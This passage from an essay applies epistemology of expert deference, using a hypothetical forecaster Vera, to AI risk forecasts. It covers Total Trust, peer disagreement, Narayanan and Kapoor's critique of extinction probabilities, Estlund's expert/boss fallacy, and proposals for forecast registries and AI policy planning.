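The expert supplies only the probabilities, and Ines still decides how much she cares about each outcome. Worsnip similarly warns that an economist may know which policies would increase national income but has no special authority on whether national income is the right thing to increase. Vera might know how likely an attack is without knowing how much the firm's records matter to Ines.

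Dorst and colleagues prove that preferring to hand over decisions in this way is equivalent to a principle they call *Total Trust*:

E_π(*X* | E(*X*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*.

Here *X* is any quantity, such as the money Ines will lose in an attack. E(*X*) is the expert's estimate of it, E_π is Ines's own estimate, and *t* can be any number. If Ines learns that the expert expects a loss of at least £50,000, she should expect to lose at least that much too, though she doesn't have to match the expert's figure.

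Total Trust gives the right answer about both pairs of forecasters. Suppose Vera is 90% sure that she is better, and the rival is 80% sure that he is. If Ines learns that the better forecaster gives Vera at least a 90% chance of being better, she can infer that the better forecaster is Vera. Her probability that Vera is better rises to 100%, which satisfies Total Trust's requirement that it be at least 90%. With the humble pair, if Ines learns that the better forecaster gives Vera at least an 80% chance, she can infer that the better forecaster is the rival. Her probability that Vera is better then falls to zero, which violates Total Trust, so she doesn't count as deferring.

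It matters that the principle covers estimates of quantities as well as probabilities. Dorst and colleagues found a case in which someone follows the expert on every probability but would still refuse to let the expert decide. Adapted to AI, the case involves an investment that gains 29 if progress is slow, loses 3 if it is moderate and loses 13 if it is fast. The expert has some evidence about which kind of progress is coming, so the expert's probabilities depend on which it is.

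| Whose probabilities | Slow | Moderate | Fast | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 17% | 56% | 27% | −0.26 |
| Expert, if progress will be slow | 45% | 10% | 45% | 6.9 |
| Expert, if progress will be moderate | 15% | 70% | 15% | 0.3 |
| Expert, if progress will be fast | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.6 |

For example, if Ines learns that the expert gives slow progress at least a 30% chance, her own probability for it rises to 39%. Something similar happens with every other claim about AI progress. But the expert is certain to recommend the investment, and Ines expects to lose money on it. The problem shows up as a failure of Total Trust, because the expert's estimate of the return is always at least 0.3 and Ines's is below zero.

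Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Expecting the expert to get a better Brier score isn't enough for Total Trust. Someone can expect that and still not want the expert to make all her decisions, because some decisions depend heavily on small differences in the estimates that hardly affect the Brier score.

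### Deferring about one subject

Almost nobody deserves deference about everything. Dorst and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster, whom we trust about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas. They therefore define a local version of their principle, restricted to quantities that depend on the answer to a particular question. Under this version, Ines might still let the better member of the humble pair decide whether to protect her records, though she shouldn't let that person decide which of the two is better.

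Local deference doesn't require the expert's probabilities to be exactly right. Suppose a forecaster says 100% on a quarter of occasions, 60% on half and 0% on the remaining quarter. Ines knows that events given 100% always happen, events given 60% happen half the time, and events given 0% never happen. Before hearing a forecast, she would give every event a 50% chance, so the forecaster's figures are much more useful than her own. She should be glad to let the forecaster decide for her, although she would do even better to hear the forecasts and treat every 60% as 50%.

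So Ines could sensibly defer to a forecaster she knew to be slightly overconfident. But to know this, she would need evidence about how that person's forecasts compare with what happens, and she has no such evidence about Vera.

### Vera can fail the test

The Total Trust formula contains Ines's estimates and her opinions about the expert's estimates, but not the expert's actual success rate. So Vera can be the most reliable forecaster in the world and still fail the test, because Ines has no reason to expect better decisions from her. A fraud can pass it by forging an impressive track record.

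The theory describes what it is for Ines to defer, given what she believes, so this isn't a mistake in the theory. It is a precise version of the second rule, about following one's evidence. But we can't use it to find out who is reliable, because if Ines gives too much weight to famous people, Total Trust will require her to let them decide.

The theory can also help with the first rule, because the "expert" can be a description instead of a named person. Ines may not know which of the ten forecasters is accurate, but she can still defer to *whichever of them is accurate*. Dorst and colleagues prove that her opinions must then be an average of the opinions the expert might have. She will usually give more weight to a forecaster's opinion if she thinks that forecaster is more likely to be the accurate one.

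### Ten forecasters, one of them accurate

Suppose Ines knows that exactly one of the ten forecasters is accurate, meaning that she should adopt that person's probability if she knew who it was. The other nine forecasts contain no information. Each forecaster is equally likely to be the accurate one, and their numbers don't help her identify that person. Vera says there is a 50% chance of an attack that destroys the firm's records, and the rest all say 1%.

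There is a one in ten chance that Vera is accurate and a nine in ten chance that somebody else is. Ines's probability should therefore be

0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 1% = 5.9%.

The median of the ten forecasts is only 1%. The median did well in the 2022 tournament, but there was no reason to think that nine out of ten of its participants were contributing nothing. If Ines used the median here, she would be acting as if she knew Vera was wrong.

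The calculation depends a good deal on what Ines knows about the group, because a lone dissenter deserves some weight only if she could be accurate even though nobody agrees with her. Suppose Ines knew that *two* of the ten were accurate and that accurate forecasters give the same number. Then Vera couldn't be one of them, and Ines's probability should be 1%.

Suppose Ines can buy secure copies of her records for £10,000, which would completely prevent a loss of £100,000. If she doesn't buy them, her expected loss is 5.9% of £100,000, or £5,900. That is less than the price of the copies, so she shouldn't buy them.

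If she could find out who was accurate before deciding, she would do better. One time in ten it would be Vera, and Ines would buy the copies for £10,000, because a 50% chance of losing £100,000 is much worse. Nine times in ten it would be somebody else, and she would decline and face an expected loss of £1,000. On average, her costs would be

0.1 × £10,000 + 0.9 × £1,000 = £1,900.

That is £4,000 less than £5,900, so learning who is accurate would be worth £4,000 to her.

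A larger firm with records worth £1,000,000 has an expected loss of £59,000 without copies. Its owner should buy the copies without knowing which forecaster is accurate. Finding out wouldn't save any money, because even if the 1% forecast is accurate, the expected loss is £10,000, the same as the cost of the copies. The table shows how much identifying the accurate forecaster is worth to firms of different sizes when the copies always cost £10,000.

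| Possible loss | Decision without identification | Expected cost | Expected cost with identification | Value of identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | Decline | £1,180 | £1,180 | £0 |
| £100,000 | Decline | £5,900 | £1,900 | £4,000 |
| £170,000 | Buy | £10,000 | £2,530 | £7,470 |
| £500,000 | Buy | £10,000 | £5,500 | £4,500 |
| £1,000,000 | Buy | £10,000 | £10,000 | £0 |

Identifying the reliable forecaster matters most when the options are about equally good. When the possible loss is very small or very large compared with the cost of preventing it, the right choice is the same whichever forecaster is accurate.

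In the example, Vera also fails the test of handing over decisions. She would buy the copies for Ines's firm because she thinks there is a 50% chance of an attack. The copies would cost £10,000, while Ines expects to lose only £5,900 by declining, so Ines should prefer to make the decision herself. If Vera is in fact the accurate forecaster, declining has an expected cost of £50,000, and Ines would have made an expensive mistake despite using all her evidence properly.

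Buying the copies becomes the better choice for Ines once she thinks Vera has more than about an 18% chance of being the accurate forecaster. She currently gives Vera a 10% chance, or odds of one to nine. Evidence that doubled Vera's odds would raise Ines's probability of an attack to 9.9%, and slightly stronger evidence would take it past the 10% she needs. Even weak signs of reliability, such as a forecaster having no financial stake in the answer, can therefore change a close decision.

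### Should Vera hold her view or move towards the others?

Vera can see the other nine forecasts too. Suppose all ten forecasters made their forecasts before seeing one another's, so none has adjusted for the disagreement yet. Vera has to decide whether to stay at 50%.

The case for moving is that she has no more evidence than Ines about which of the ten is accurate, since all ten find their own reasoning convincing. If she thinks she has a one in ten chance of being the accurate one, she should put the chance of an attack at 5.9%, as Ines does.

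She can expect moving from 50% to 5.9% to make her forecast much more accurate. If she stays at 50%, her Brier score will be 0.25 whatever happens. If she moves to 5.9%, her expected score is 0.44 if she was the accurate one and 0.01 if somebody else was. She gives these possibilities chances of one in ten and nine in ten, so her overall expected score is only about 0.06.

A forecaster who was certain that she had read the evidence correctly would have no reason to revise her forecast when someone with the same evidence disagreed. Dorst, in *Evidence*, gives the example of two colleagues judging which of two drawn spoons is longer. You are fairly confident that it is the top one, then learn that your colleague Disa, who has the same evidence, isn't confident. If you were certain that the evidence supported your opinion, you would conclude that Disa had misread it, and you would learn nothing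 about the spoons from her opinion. Dorst thinks that ignoring her would clearly be wrong, so you must not have been certain what your evidence supported. He compares this to being on a panel whose most careful member may not know that she is.

Vera is like that panel member. She has read the same papers as the others and can't be certain that the papers support 50%. If nine others read them and say 1%, their answers are some evidence that the papers support a lower number than she thought.

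Vera has a case for keeping her forecast of 50% because, by stipulation, she has read the papers correctly. On what philosophers call the *right reasons* view, the evidence about AI supports 50% and other people's mistakes don't change that, so moving to 5.9% would mean giving up a good forecast because of nine worthless ones.

The theory of Dorst and colleagues doesn't settle the matter. They distinguish a person's first hunch from her final opinion, which takes her doubts about that hunch into account. For an expert to deserve deference in their sense, her final opinion has to be a weighted average of her own hunch and the final opinions of the other people she thinks might be the expert. The theory allows her to give her hunch any weight, from all of it, which is the right reasons view, to none. If Vera's hunch is 50%, the others' final opinion is 1%, and she gives her hunch half the weight,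 she will end up at 25.5%.

But the advice "hold your view if you are the one who read the evidence correctly" has the same defect as "defer to whoever is reliable", because Vera can't tell whether she is that person. If all ten forecasters try to follow it, the nine who are wrong will also hold their views. The advice helps only people who already have some reason to think they are right.

Vera may have such a reason if, for example, she has read the others' arguments and found that several of them overlooked a recent result. If this makes her 40% confident that she is the accurate one, her probability of an attack should be 20.6%. She should still move a long way from 50%, but not nearly as far as Ines.

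Another argument for holding her view is that doing so can help the group find the truth. Worsnip mentions John Stuart Mill's idea that communities find more truths when some people are willing to challenge the accepted opinion. He also discusses the Condorcet Jury Theorem. Under this theorem, the majority of a large group is very likely to be right if each member is right more often than chance and the members are fairly independent of one another, which they aren't if they all defer.

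If all ten forecasters move to 5.9% and publish only that, nobody can see that one of them disagreed. Learning who was accurate would then not help Ines, because that person would say 5.9% like everyone else. If only Vera moves, the result is worse. Ines will see one forecast of 5.9% and nine of 1%, and if she averages them as before, she will get about 1.5%. She will have counted the nine forecasters' opinions twice, once in their own forecasts and again in Vera's. If her records were worth £500,000, she would then decline the copies when she ought to buy them.

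This is a good argument about what Vera should publish, but a weaker one about what she should believe. Worsnip points out that a belief doesn't become rational just because it would help people find the truth in the long run, unless we accept the controversial view that what we ought to believe depends on such consequences. A scientist can spend years testing an unpopular theory while thinking it is probably false, and her colleagues will still benefit from her work.

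Without special evidence that she is the accurate one, Vera should therefore believe something close to 5.9% and use that figure in her own decisions. When she publishes her forecast, she should say that her own reading of the evidence gives 50% and that allowing for the other forecasters lowers it to 5.9%. Ines should use the 50% in her average.

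## Can policy rest on expertise that cannot be demonstrated?

Ines spends her own money when she decides whether to protect her records, but a government that acts on a forecast about AI spends other people's money and may forbid things they want to do. If a minister bans a product because Vera gives a disaster a 20% chance, the people who sell it will ask why anyone should believe Vera.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think forecasters have no good answer. They argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of an estimated probability of human extinction from AI that it can't justify to them. One of their examples is a rule against releasing "open" AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The rule would immediately disadvantage people who benefit from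 open models, to reduce a risk that many of them doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to academics making such forecasts, or to companies using them in their own planning.

### Ways to justify a number

An insurer can justify its estimate of a driver's risk by pointing to the accidents of similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which past data the insurer uses, which is good enough for an insurance company. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed reference classes such as extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these can be used to estimate how likely people are to build an AI system far more capable than themselves, or to lose control of it.

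A good theory can make up for a lack of similar cases. Nobody has seen a very large asteroid impact, but astronomers know of thousands of small ones and can work out from them how often large ones should happen. They can also estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests around the world. AI researchers have no comparable theory. Some have predicted how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming it will need about as much as a brain. This assumption is shaky, and it doesn't help predict whether people could control such an AI.

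That leaves the forecasters' own judgment. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the participants' written reasons and found the same kind of speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent AI.

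A good track record may not be enough reason to trust a forecaster who can't explain a number. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we wouldn't believe someone with an excellent record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year, because aliens are too unlike elections. They add that track records are very bad at exposing people who exaggerate small risks. They compare two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better score. That figure is for the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. With the Brier score,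 it would take about a trillion.

These numbers are large partly because of the test's design. The two forecasters agree on most of the events, and luck affects their scores more when they forecast different events. If both forecast the same events, all with true probabilities below 1%, between 1,000 and 2,000 forecasts would be enough with the logarithmic score. A test on bank failures could supply that many, but the objection about aliens is harder to answer, because someone who judges bank failures well may have no special insight into AI.

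### From "not shown to be reliable" to "unreliable"

Narayanan and Kapoor's title calls the probabilities unreliable, but most of their arguments support a weaker conclusion, that nobody has shown any of these probabilities to be reliable. Everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about missing reference classes, theories and records would still be true in Vera's world, where her forecasts are reliable by stipulation.

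The wide disagreement is good evidence that many of the forecasters are unreliable, but not that all are. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to saying that all are when they claim that forecasters have no special knowledge, evidence or models that would make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. They base this largely on the reasons forecasters wrote down, which are a poor guide to some kinds of skill. The pottery specialist couldn't have written down a good reason for calling a shard Toltec. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that people have only a limited ability to explain their intuitive reasoning, so Vera's number might rest on relevant experience that she can't describe.

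Their argument about policy depends only on the weaker claim. If a minister must be able to explain a restriction to the people it affects, and Vera can't give her an explanation, the minister can't use Vera's number, however good it is. The stronger claim, that everyone is only guessing, matters when deciding whether to spend money looking for reliable forecasters, because if it is true, there are none to find.

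Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to think the estimates are too high. These would be defeaters, meaning reasons to distrust the estimates, and not just a lack of support for them. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and giving a high probability of doom has become a way for people who work on AI safety to show commitment. These are fair reasons for suspicion, although we can't tell from them how large the bias is.

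Another of their reasons is weaker. They think an unsure forecaster will report the higher end of her range, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens. But a forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%. This is about fifty times the lower figure, but it isn't an exaggeration, because it is the probability her two guesses imply.

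### Doing nothing also rests on an estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject policies such as restricting AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader replied in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it.

Suppose a government is considering a rule that companies must test AI systems for dangerous abilities before releasing them. The rule would cost £2 billion and reduce the chance of a £10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth, for example from 1% to 0.9%. Its expected benefit is £10 trillion multiplied by a tenth of the risk, which exceeds the cost if the risk is above 0.2%. A government that rejects the rule purely because of its cost is therefore acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if it has never written down a number.

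In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor say that people who want to restrict freedom must justify their estimates, while people who oppose restrictions need not. Courts use a similar rule when they acquit a defendant who hasn't been shown to be innocent. But the burden of proof doesn't always fall on those who want a restriction. If a company wants to store explosives beside a school, most people would expect the company to show that this is safe. The two sides disagree partly about whether releasing a powerful AI system is more like storing explosives or publishing a book.

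They also recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". The same reader asked whether policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. Under the testing rule, for example, the tests might have ordinary benefits, such as finding faults that would have annoyed customers, and these would reduce the net cost of protection against a catastrophe.

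| Ordinary benefits of the tests | Net cost | The rule is worthwhile if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | £2 billion | 0.2% |
| £1.5 billion | £0.5 billion | 0.05% |
| £1.9 billion | £0.1 billion | 0.01% |
| More than £2 billion | None | 0% |

The rule passes Narayanan and Kapoor's test only in the last row. It fails in the third row, even though it would be worthwhile there for anyone who puts the risk above one in 10,000. A less strict test would allow measures that are worthwhile on most of the estimates that reasonable people hold.

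Narayanan and Kapoor are right to worry about where such calculations lead when the possible loss has no limit. If we put the loss at £10,000 trillion, the figure in the first row falls to 0.0002%, and almost any precaution looks worthwhile. How much we value future lives then matters more than any forecast. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God.

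### Their later advice

Narayanan and Kapoor later set out their own approach in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They describe what they take to be the median outcome, without putting probabilities on it, and recommend that governments aim to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from harm. Austin ML Journal Club's summary, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), lists four kinds of measures: protecting democratic institutions, building the technical and policy skills needed for defence, taking steps that help however AI develops, and taking steps that make sense if AI remains under human control.

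Measures of the last kind depend on a forecast, because they could be harmful if people lose control. Narayanan's advice on a slide also titled *AI as Normal Technology* is to "improve resilience, promote diffusion", and the second part of that advice depends on a forecast too. Encouraging hospitals and banks to adopt AI quickly is sensible if the main danger is missing out on its benefits, but less so if Vera is right that a serious failure is likely.

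*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, rejects the idea that governments can set aside a category of "speculative" risks, or need not prepare for risks that are not yet immediate. It predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, so a government that waited for clear evidence might have little time to respond. That prediction also rests on disputed forecasts, so it can't settle who should bear the burden of proof. Still, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two sides largely agree about near-term policy priorities, despite their fundamental disagreement about the long term.

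### Why knowing best doesn't put someone in charge

So far, the problem has been that nobody can tell whether Vera is reliable. The political philosopher David Estlund argues that even real expertise doesn't entitle anyone to rule. *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund 2009) compares politics with medicine. We have good reason to defer to a doctor's knowledge, but her right to operate on us comes mainly from our consent. Estlund calls the step from "she knows what should be done" to "she should be in charge" the *expert/boss fallacy*.

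According to Estlund, political power needs a justification that is acceptable to all *qualified* points of view. Crazy or vicious views don't qualify, so a Nazi can't block a law by objecting to equality. But a view can be mistaken and still qualify. Even if the pope had a direct line to God, the state couldn't appeal to Catholic doctrine to justify forcing atheists to obey.

Estlund applied the same test to economists in a 2006 exchange on Cato Unbound. Even if economists know best which policies work, a reasonable citizen might worry that highly educated people share some unnoticed trait that distorts their judgment, so she needn't accept a system that gives them extra votes. Vera is in a worse position than economists, who at least belong to a recognized profession. Even if one minister discovered how reliable Vera is, reasonable people who hadn't seen the evidence could still object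 to obeying her.

Estlund still thinks it matters whether governments make good decisions. A coin toss would be as fair as an election, but nobody thinks it could justify a law. He compares democracy to trial by jury. Jurors make mistakes, but trials tend to reach the right verdict, and everyone can see that they do. A jailer must therefore keep a convicted prisoner locked up even if she thinks he is innocent. Likewise, citizens can have a duty to obey a mistaken law because it came from a procedure that tends to produce good ones.

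This makes Estlund less demanding than Narayanan and Kapoor about any particular law. For him, the procedure for making laws must be acceptable to all qualified points of view, but people can form opinions from whatever sources they think best. If Vera persuades most members of parliament that open models are dangerous, and they vote to restrict them, the law could be legitimate even though reasonable people doubt her estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor would need a further principle that the reasons for each restrictive law must be acceptable to every reasonable person. That principle would threaten many ordinary laws, such as minimum wage laws, which rest on economic forecasts that reasonable people also dispute.

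### Critics of Estlund's requirement

Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, argues that Estlund has not ruled out every kind of *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know best. People who discuss epistocracy usually imagine a small elite that decides everything. A milder version might give teachers' votes more weight on education and judges' votes more weight on criminal justice, so that everybody had extra influence on some questions. Most people already accept one mild version, because they think children shouldn't vote.

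He also objects to Estlund's appeal to unnoticed biases. An educated minority might have a hidden bias, but so might the majority. A country must use some voting system, and an objection that applies equally to all of them gives no reason to choose one over another. Similarly, the objection that nobody has shown an estimate about AI to be reliable can't by itself favour leaving AI unrestricted, because nobody has shown that the estimates behind that policy are reliable either.

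Lippert-Rasmussen gives a different reason to doubt that experts should rule: people may not cooperate with them. Suppose Vera would design a security rule that prevents 90 out of 100 attacks if every firm follows it, but only half of firms would follow a rule from someone they never chose. If each firm that complies gets the full protection, her rule would prevent 45 attacks. Parliament's weaker rule would prevent only 60 with full compliance, but 95% of firms would follow it because they had a say, so it would prevent 57. He claims only that knowing best doesn't guarantee better results, not that experts' rules always do worse.

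In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff (2016) rejects rule by experts with an argument that doesn't depend on which points of view are qualified. He defines an expert as someone who judges a subject more reliably than others, whether or not they recognize it, so Vera counts as an expert. But on his account, an expert's authority has to help people do what they ought to do anyway. It can help only if people are better at identifying the expert than at answering the original question themselves.

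Suppose a citizen must answer a series of yes-or-no questions about AI safety, and he is right 70% of the time when he thinks for himself. Vera is right 90% of the time, and a rival who always gives the opposite answer is right 10% of the time. If the citizen tosses a coin on each question to decide which of them to defer to, he will be right 50% of the time. Deferring improves his answers only if he picks Vera more than 75% of the time, and since nobody can tell that Vera is reliable, he has no reason to expect that he will.

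Viehoff adds that a country's citizens would have to converge on the *same* expert, because a government can't coordinate them if half obey Vera and half obey her rival. Laws also involve moral choices, such as how much freedom to give up for safety. People judge moral experts by their own moral views, so those who disagree about morality will usually choose different experts. A scored record of technical forecasts wouldn't solve this problem.

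However, Viehoff leaves a useful role for expertise that the public can't recognize. Suppose the law creates an AI safety commissioner, whose authority comes from the office and not from the skill of whoever holds it. If Vera gets the job instead of someone less reliable, everyone benefits, even if no citizen can tell that she was the better choice. People can know that they should follow the commissioner's rules without knowing that she is an expert. But whoever appoints the commissioner needs some evidence about the candidates, or they could choose Vera only by luck.

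### Rule by expert institutions

In *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, Jeffrey defends giving organizations of experts some political power within their own subjects. She argues that the United States might handle disasters better if an emergency declaration by the National Weather Service automatically activated the federal disaster agency's powers. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, critics complained that the president had appointed an inexperienced director to the agency and that local politicians had been slow to declare an emergency.

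Jeffrey answers the charge that such power is illegitimate by arguing that governments may interfere with people's freedom for good reasons but not arbitrarily, and that expert institutions are especially good at acting on reasons. Estlund could reply that a reason may be good even if not everyone can see that it is. Jeffrey acknowledges that citizens who can't follow the experts' reasoning may have no rational way to challenge it, and so may lose their voice in politics. She suggests that the institutions should give people several options. For example, an AI regulator could let a company choose between an outside safety test, a slower release and proof that it can pay for any damage.

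Jeffrey's proposal relies on expertise that outsiders already recognize. Scientific communities have standards for deciding who is an expert in medicine or climate science, and she thinks most people accept those standards. Weather forecasters also have long public records of their forecasts. An institution that tests existing AI systems could earn similar recognition because other testers can repeat its work. Nobody has comparable standards for deciding who can predict the effects of AI in 2045, so her argument wouldn't justify giving power to a panel of long-range forecasters.

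### Hearing Vera without obeying her

Authority and advice need different justifications. If Vera had authority over AI companies, they would have to obey her because she said so. If she gives evidence to a parliamentary committee, the members can question her, compare her evidence with that of other witnesses, or ignore her. Estlund's requirement rules out giving her that authority while people can reasonably doubt her expertise, but it doesn't stop anyone from listening to her.

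Advice can be useful even if nobody knows whether the adviser is reliable, because other people can sometimes check it. Vera might point out that all the hospitals in a region rely on one AI supplier and have no plan for working without it. Officials can confirm this by calling the hospitals, and they may decide that a backup plan is worth having even though they can't confirm her estimate of a 20% chance that the supplier's system will fail.

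Sarma and colleagues recommend using AI forecasts in much this way. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and would be very serious. Governments could likewise ask what they would do if human-level AI arrived in three years, and identify which preparations are missing. Vera can contribute to this planning by describing a possibility that others overlooked, even if she can't prove that her probability is right.

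Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to say how a decision would change the outcome. A minister who knows only that the chance of disaster is 20% can't tell whether a testing rule would help. She could ask Vera for one probability with the rule and another without it. Only one of these forecasts can be checked against what happens, so such answers are hard to score, but they address her decision more directly.

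### Which measures need an identified expert?

Some preparations are worth making on almost any forecast, whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prepare by hiring technical staff, learning to evaluate AI systems, tracking their progress and setting up ways to coordinate with other countries. These steps cost money, though, and Sarma and colleagues warn that fear of a catastrophe can be used to defend almost any amount of spending. They also admit that many of these preparations would come too late if the shortest forecasts are right.

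Other measures can wait for evidence. Sarma and colleagues suggest that security rules should respond to what AI systems have demonstrably done, and that help for workers should respond to observed job losses. A government that follows this advice needs trustworthy testers and statisticians, who can show their results, more than it needs long-range forecasters. But it can't leave everything until the evidence arrives, because it may take years to pass the laws and set up the offices needed to pay unemployment benefits to millions of people.

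The table shows how much each kind of measure depends on finding a reliable long-range forecaster.

| Measure | Does it need one? |
|---|---|
| Testing AI systems and recording accidents | No, if the ordinary benefits cover most of the cost |
| Planning for a sudden loss of jobs | No, because a plausible scenario is enough |
| Tightening security after a system shows a dangerous ability | No, but it needs testers whom others can check |
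| Stopping AI development for ten years | Usually yes, because the costs are large and the benefits depend on the forecast |
| Promoting AI in essential services as fast as possible | Usually yes, for the same reason |

As with Ines and her ten forecasters, identifying the reliable forecaster matters only if it could change the decision. If stopping development for a year had very few downsides, a government might do it based on almost any of the published estimates.

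Sarma and colleagues advise governments to decide in advance which events should make them reconsider their plans, such as AI systems completing software projects that take people several weeks, or doing more than half of all AI research. The researchers don't want these events to trigger particular policies automatically, because it is hard to choose the right threshold or response in advance. But they observe that AI has passed many remarkable milestones without any dramatic change in policy. Governments can easily ignore an event if they haven't committed to doing anything when it happens. A law could require ministers to publish a decision, with reasons, within 60 days of the event, while leaving them free to decide that nothing needs to change.

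### When company leaders make the forecasts

According to Sarma and colleagues, some leaders of AI companies expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. They may know things that nobody else does, since they can see how their newest systems perform and how much of their companies' research is already done by AI. One of them could be reliable for reasons that outsiders can't examine.

They also have reasons to exaggerate. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talented staff, and may help bring about the progress they predict. A leader's warning that AI is dangerous could be sincere, but it could also advertise the power of the company's products.

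Outsiders can check some of the evidence, such as how much companies spend and how much computing power they use, although neither shows when human-level AI will arrive. They need to be more careful with test scores. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and answers, and that the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this. Meta entered a specially tuned version of one of its models in a public ranking that differed substantially from the version it released.

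AI companies' records of experiments and code changes are the best evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research. Sarma and colleagues want companies to keep these records in a standard form that they could share securely with regulators. A company may not want to go first, because doing so could help its competitors or invite regulation, so the researchers suggest industry-wide commitments or agreements arranged by governments. Some governments have started to gain access of their own. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, for example, has piloted arrangements for testing AI systems before release.

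Access like this would let independent people see whether a company leader described the present accurately, which they need to know before they rely on his account of where things are heading. It wouldn't prove that he can predict 2029.

### Making reliable forecasters recognizable

Besides working around the lack of recognized forecasters, governments can help remedy it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of milestones such as test scores or economic effects can help AI policy, because these happen often enough to provide evidence of skill. They want forecasters to explain clearly how they reached their numbers. Sarma and colleagues propose regular tournaments on AI questions that resolve within six to 24 months.

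Repeated questions can reveal differences between groups of forecasters fairly quickly. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. At first, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, while the superforecasters still underestimated it. A government following the experiment would have had some reason to give the researchers more weight on the next set of benchmark questions.

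A public registry could make such records useful by storing every forecast with its date and exact wording, and by preventing anyone from deleting the bad ones. People could then see how many forecasters had tried, not just the few who succeeded. The wording matters because, as Sarma and colleagues note, asking about human-level AI in a different way can move the median answer by decades. Someone independent of the AI companies should decide how each question turned out.

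The questions should also be ones the forecasters disagree about. Vera thinks that no fully automated hospital will open before 2040, and her rival expects one in 2032. Both could register a forecast on whether any hospital will run a whole ward for a month without human staff by the end of 2027. If Vera says 5% and the rival says 40%, a "yes" favours the rival by 8 to 1, and a "no" favours Vera by 0.95 to 0.60, or about 1.6 to 1. Five independent questions like this, all answered "no", would favour Vera by about 10 to 1. In practice the questions would overlap, so the evidence would be weaker.

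A registry should also record what each forecaster assumed about policy. If Vera warns that hospitals will have a serious accident, and parliament prevents it by passing a safety law, her forecast will look like a mistake. If she instead registers a 30% chance of an accident without the law and a 5% chance with it, the organizers can score only the second forecast.

Long-range models need checking too, because many people may rely on the same one. Sarma and colleagues recommend paying independent teams to rebuild the most influential models, test how much the results change when the assumptions do, and look for situations where the predictions would fail. If Vera used such a model, a team could find a mistake in it long before 2040.

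All this takes time, but less than waiting until 2045. If Vera had registered 100 questions in late 2026, with deadlines spread over the following year, the minister who has to decide in 2028 would have results for all of them.
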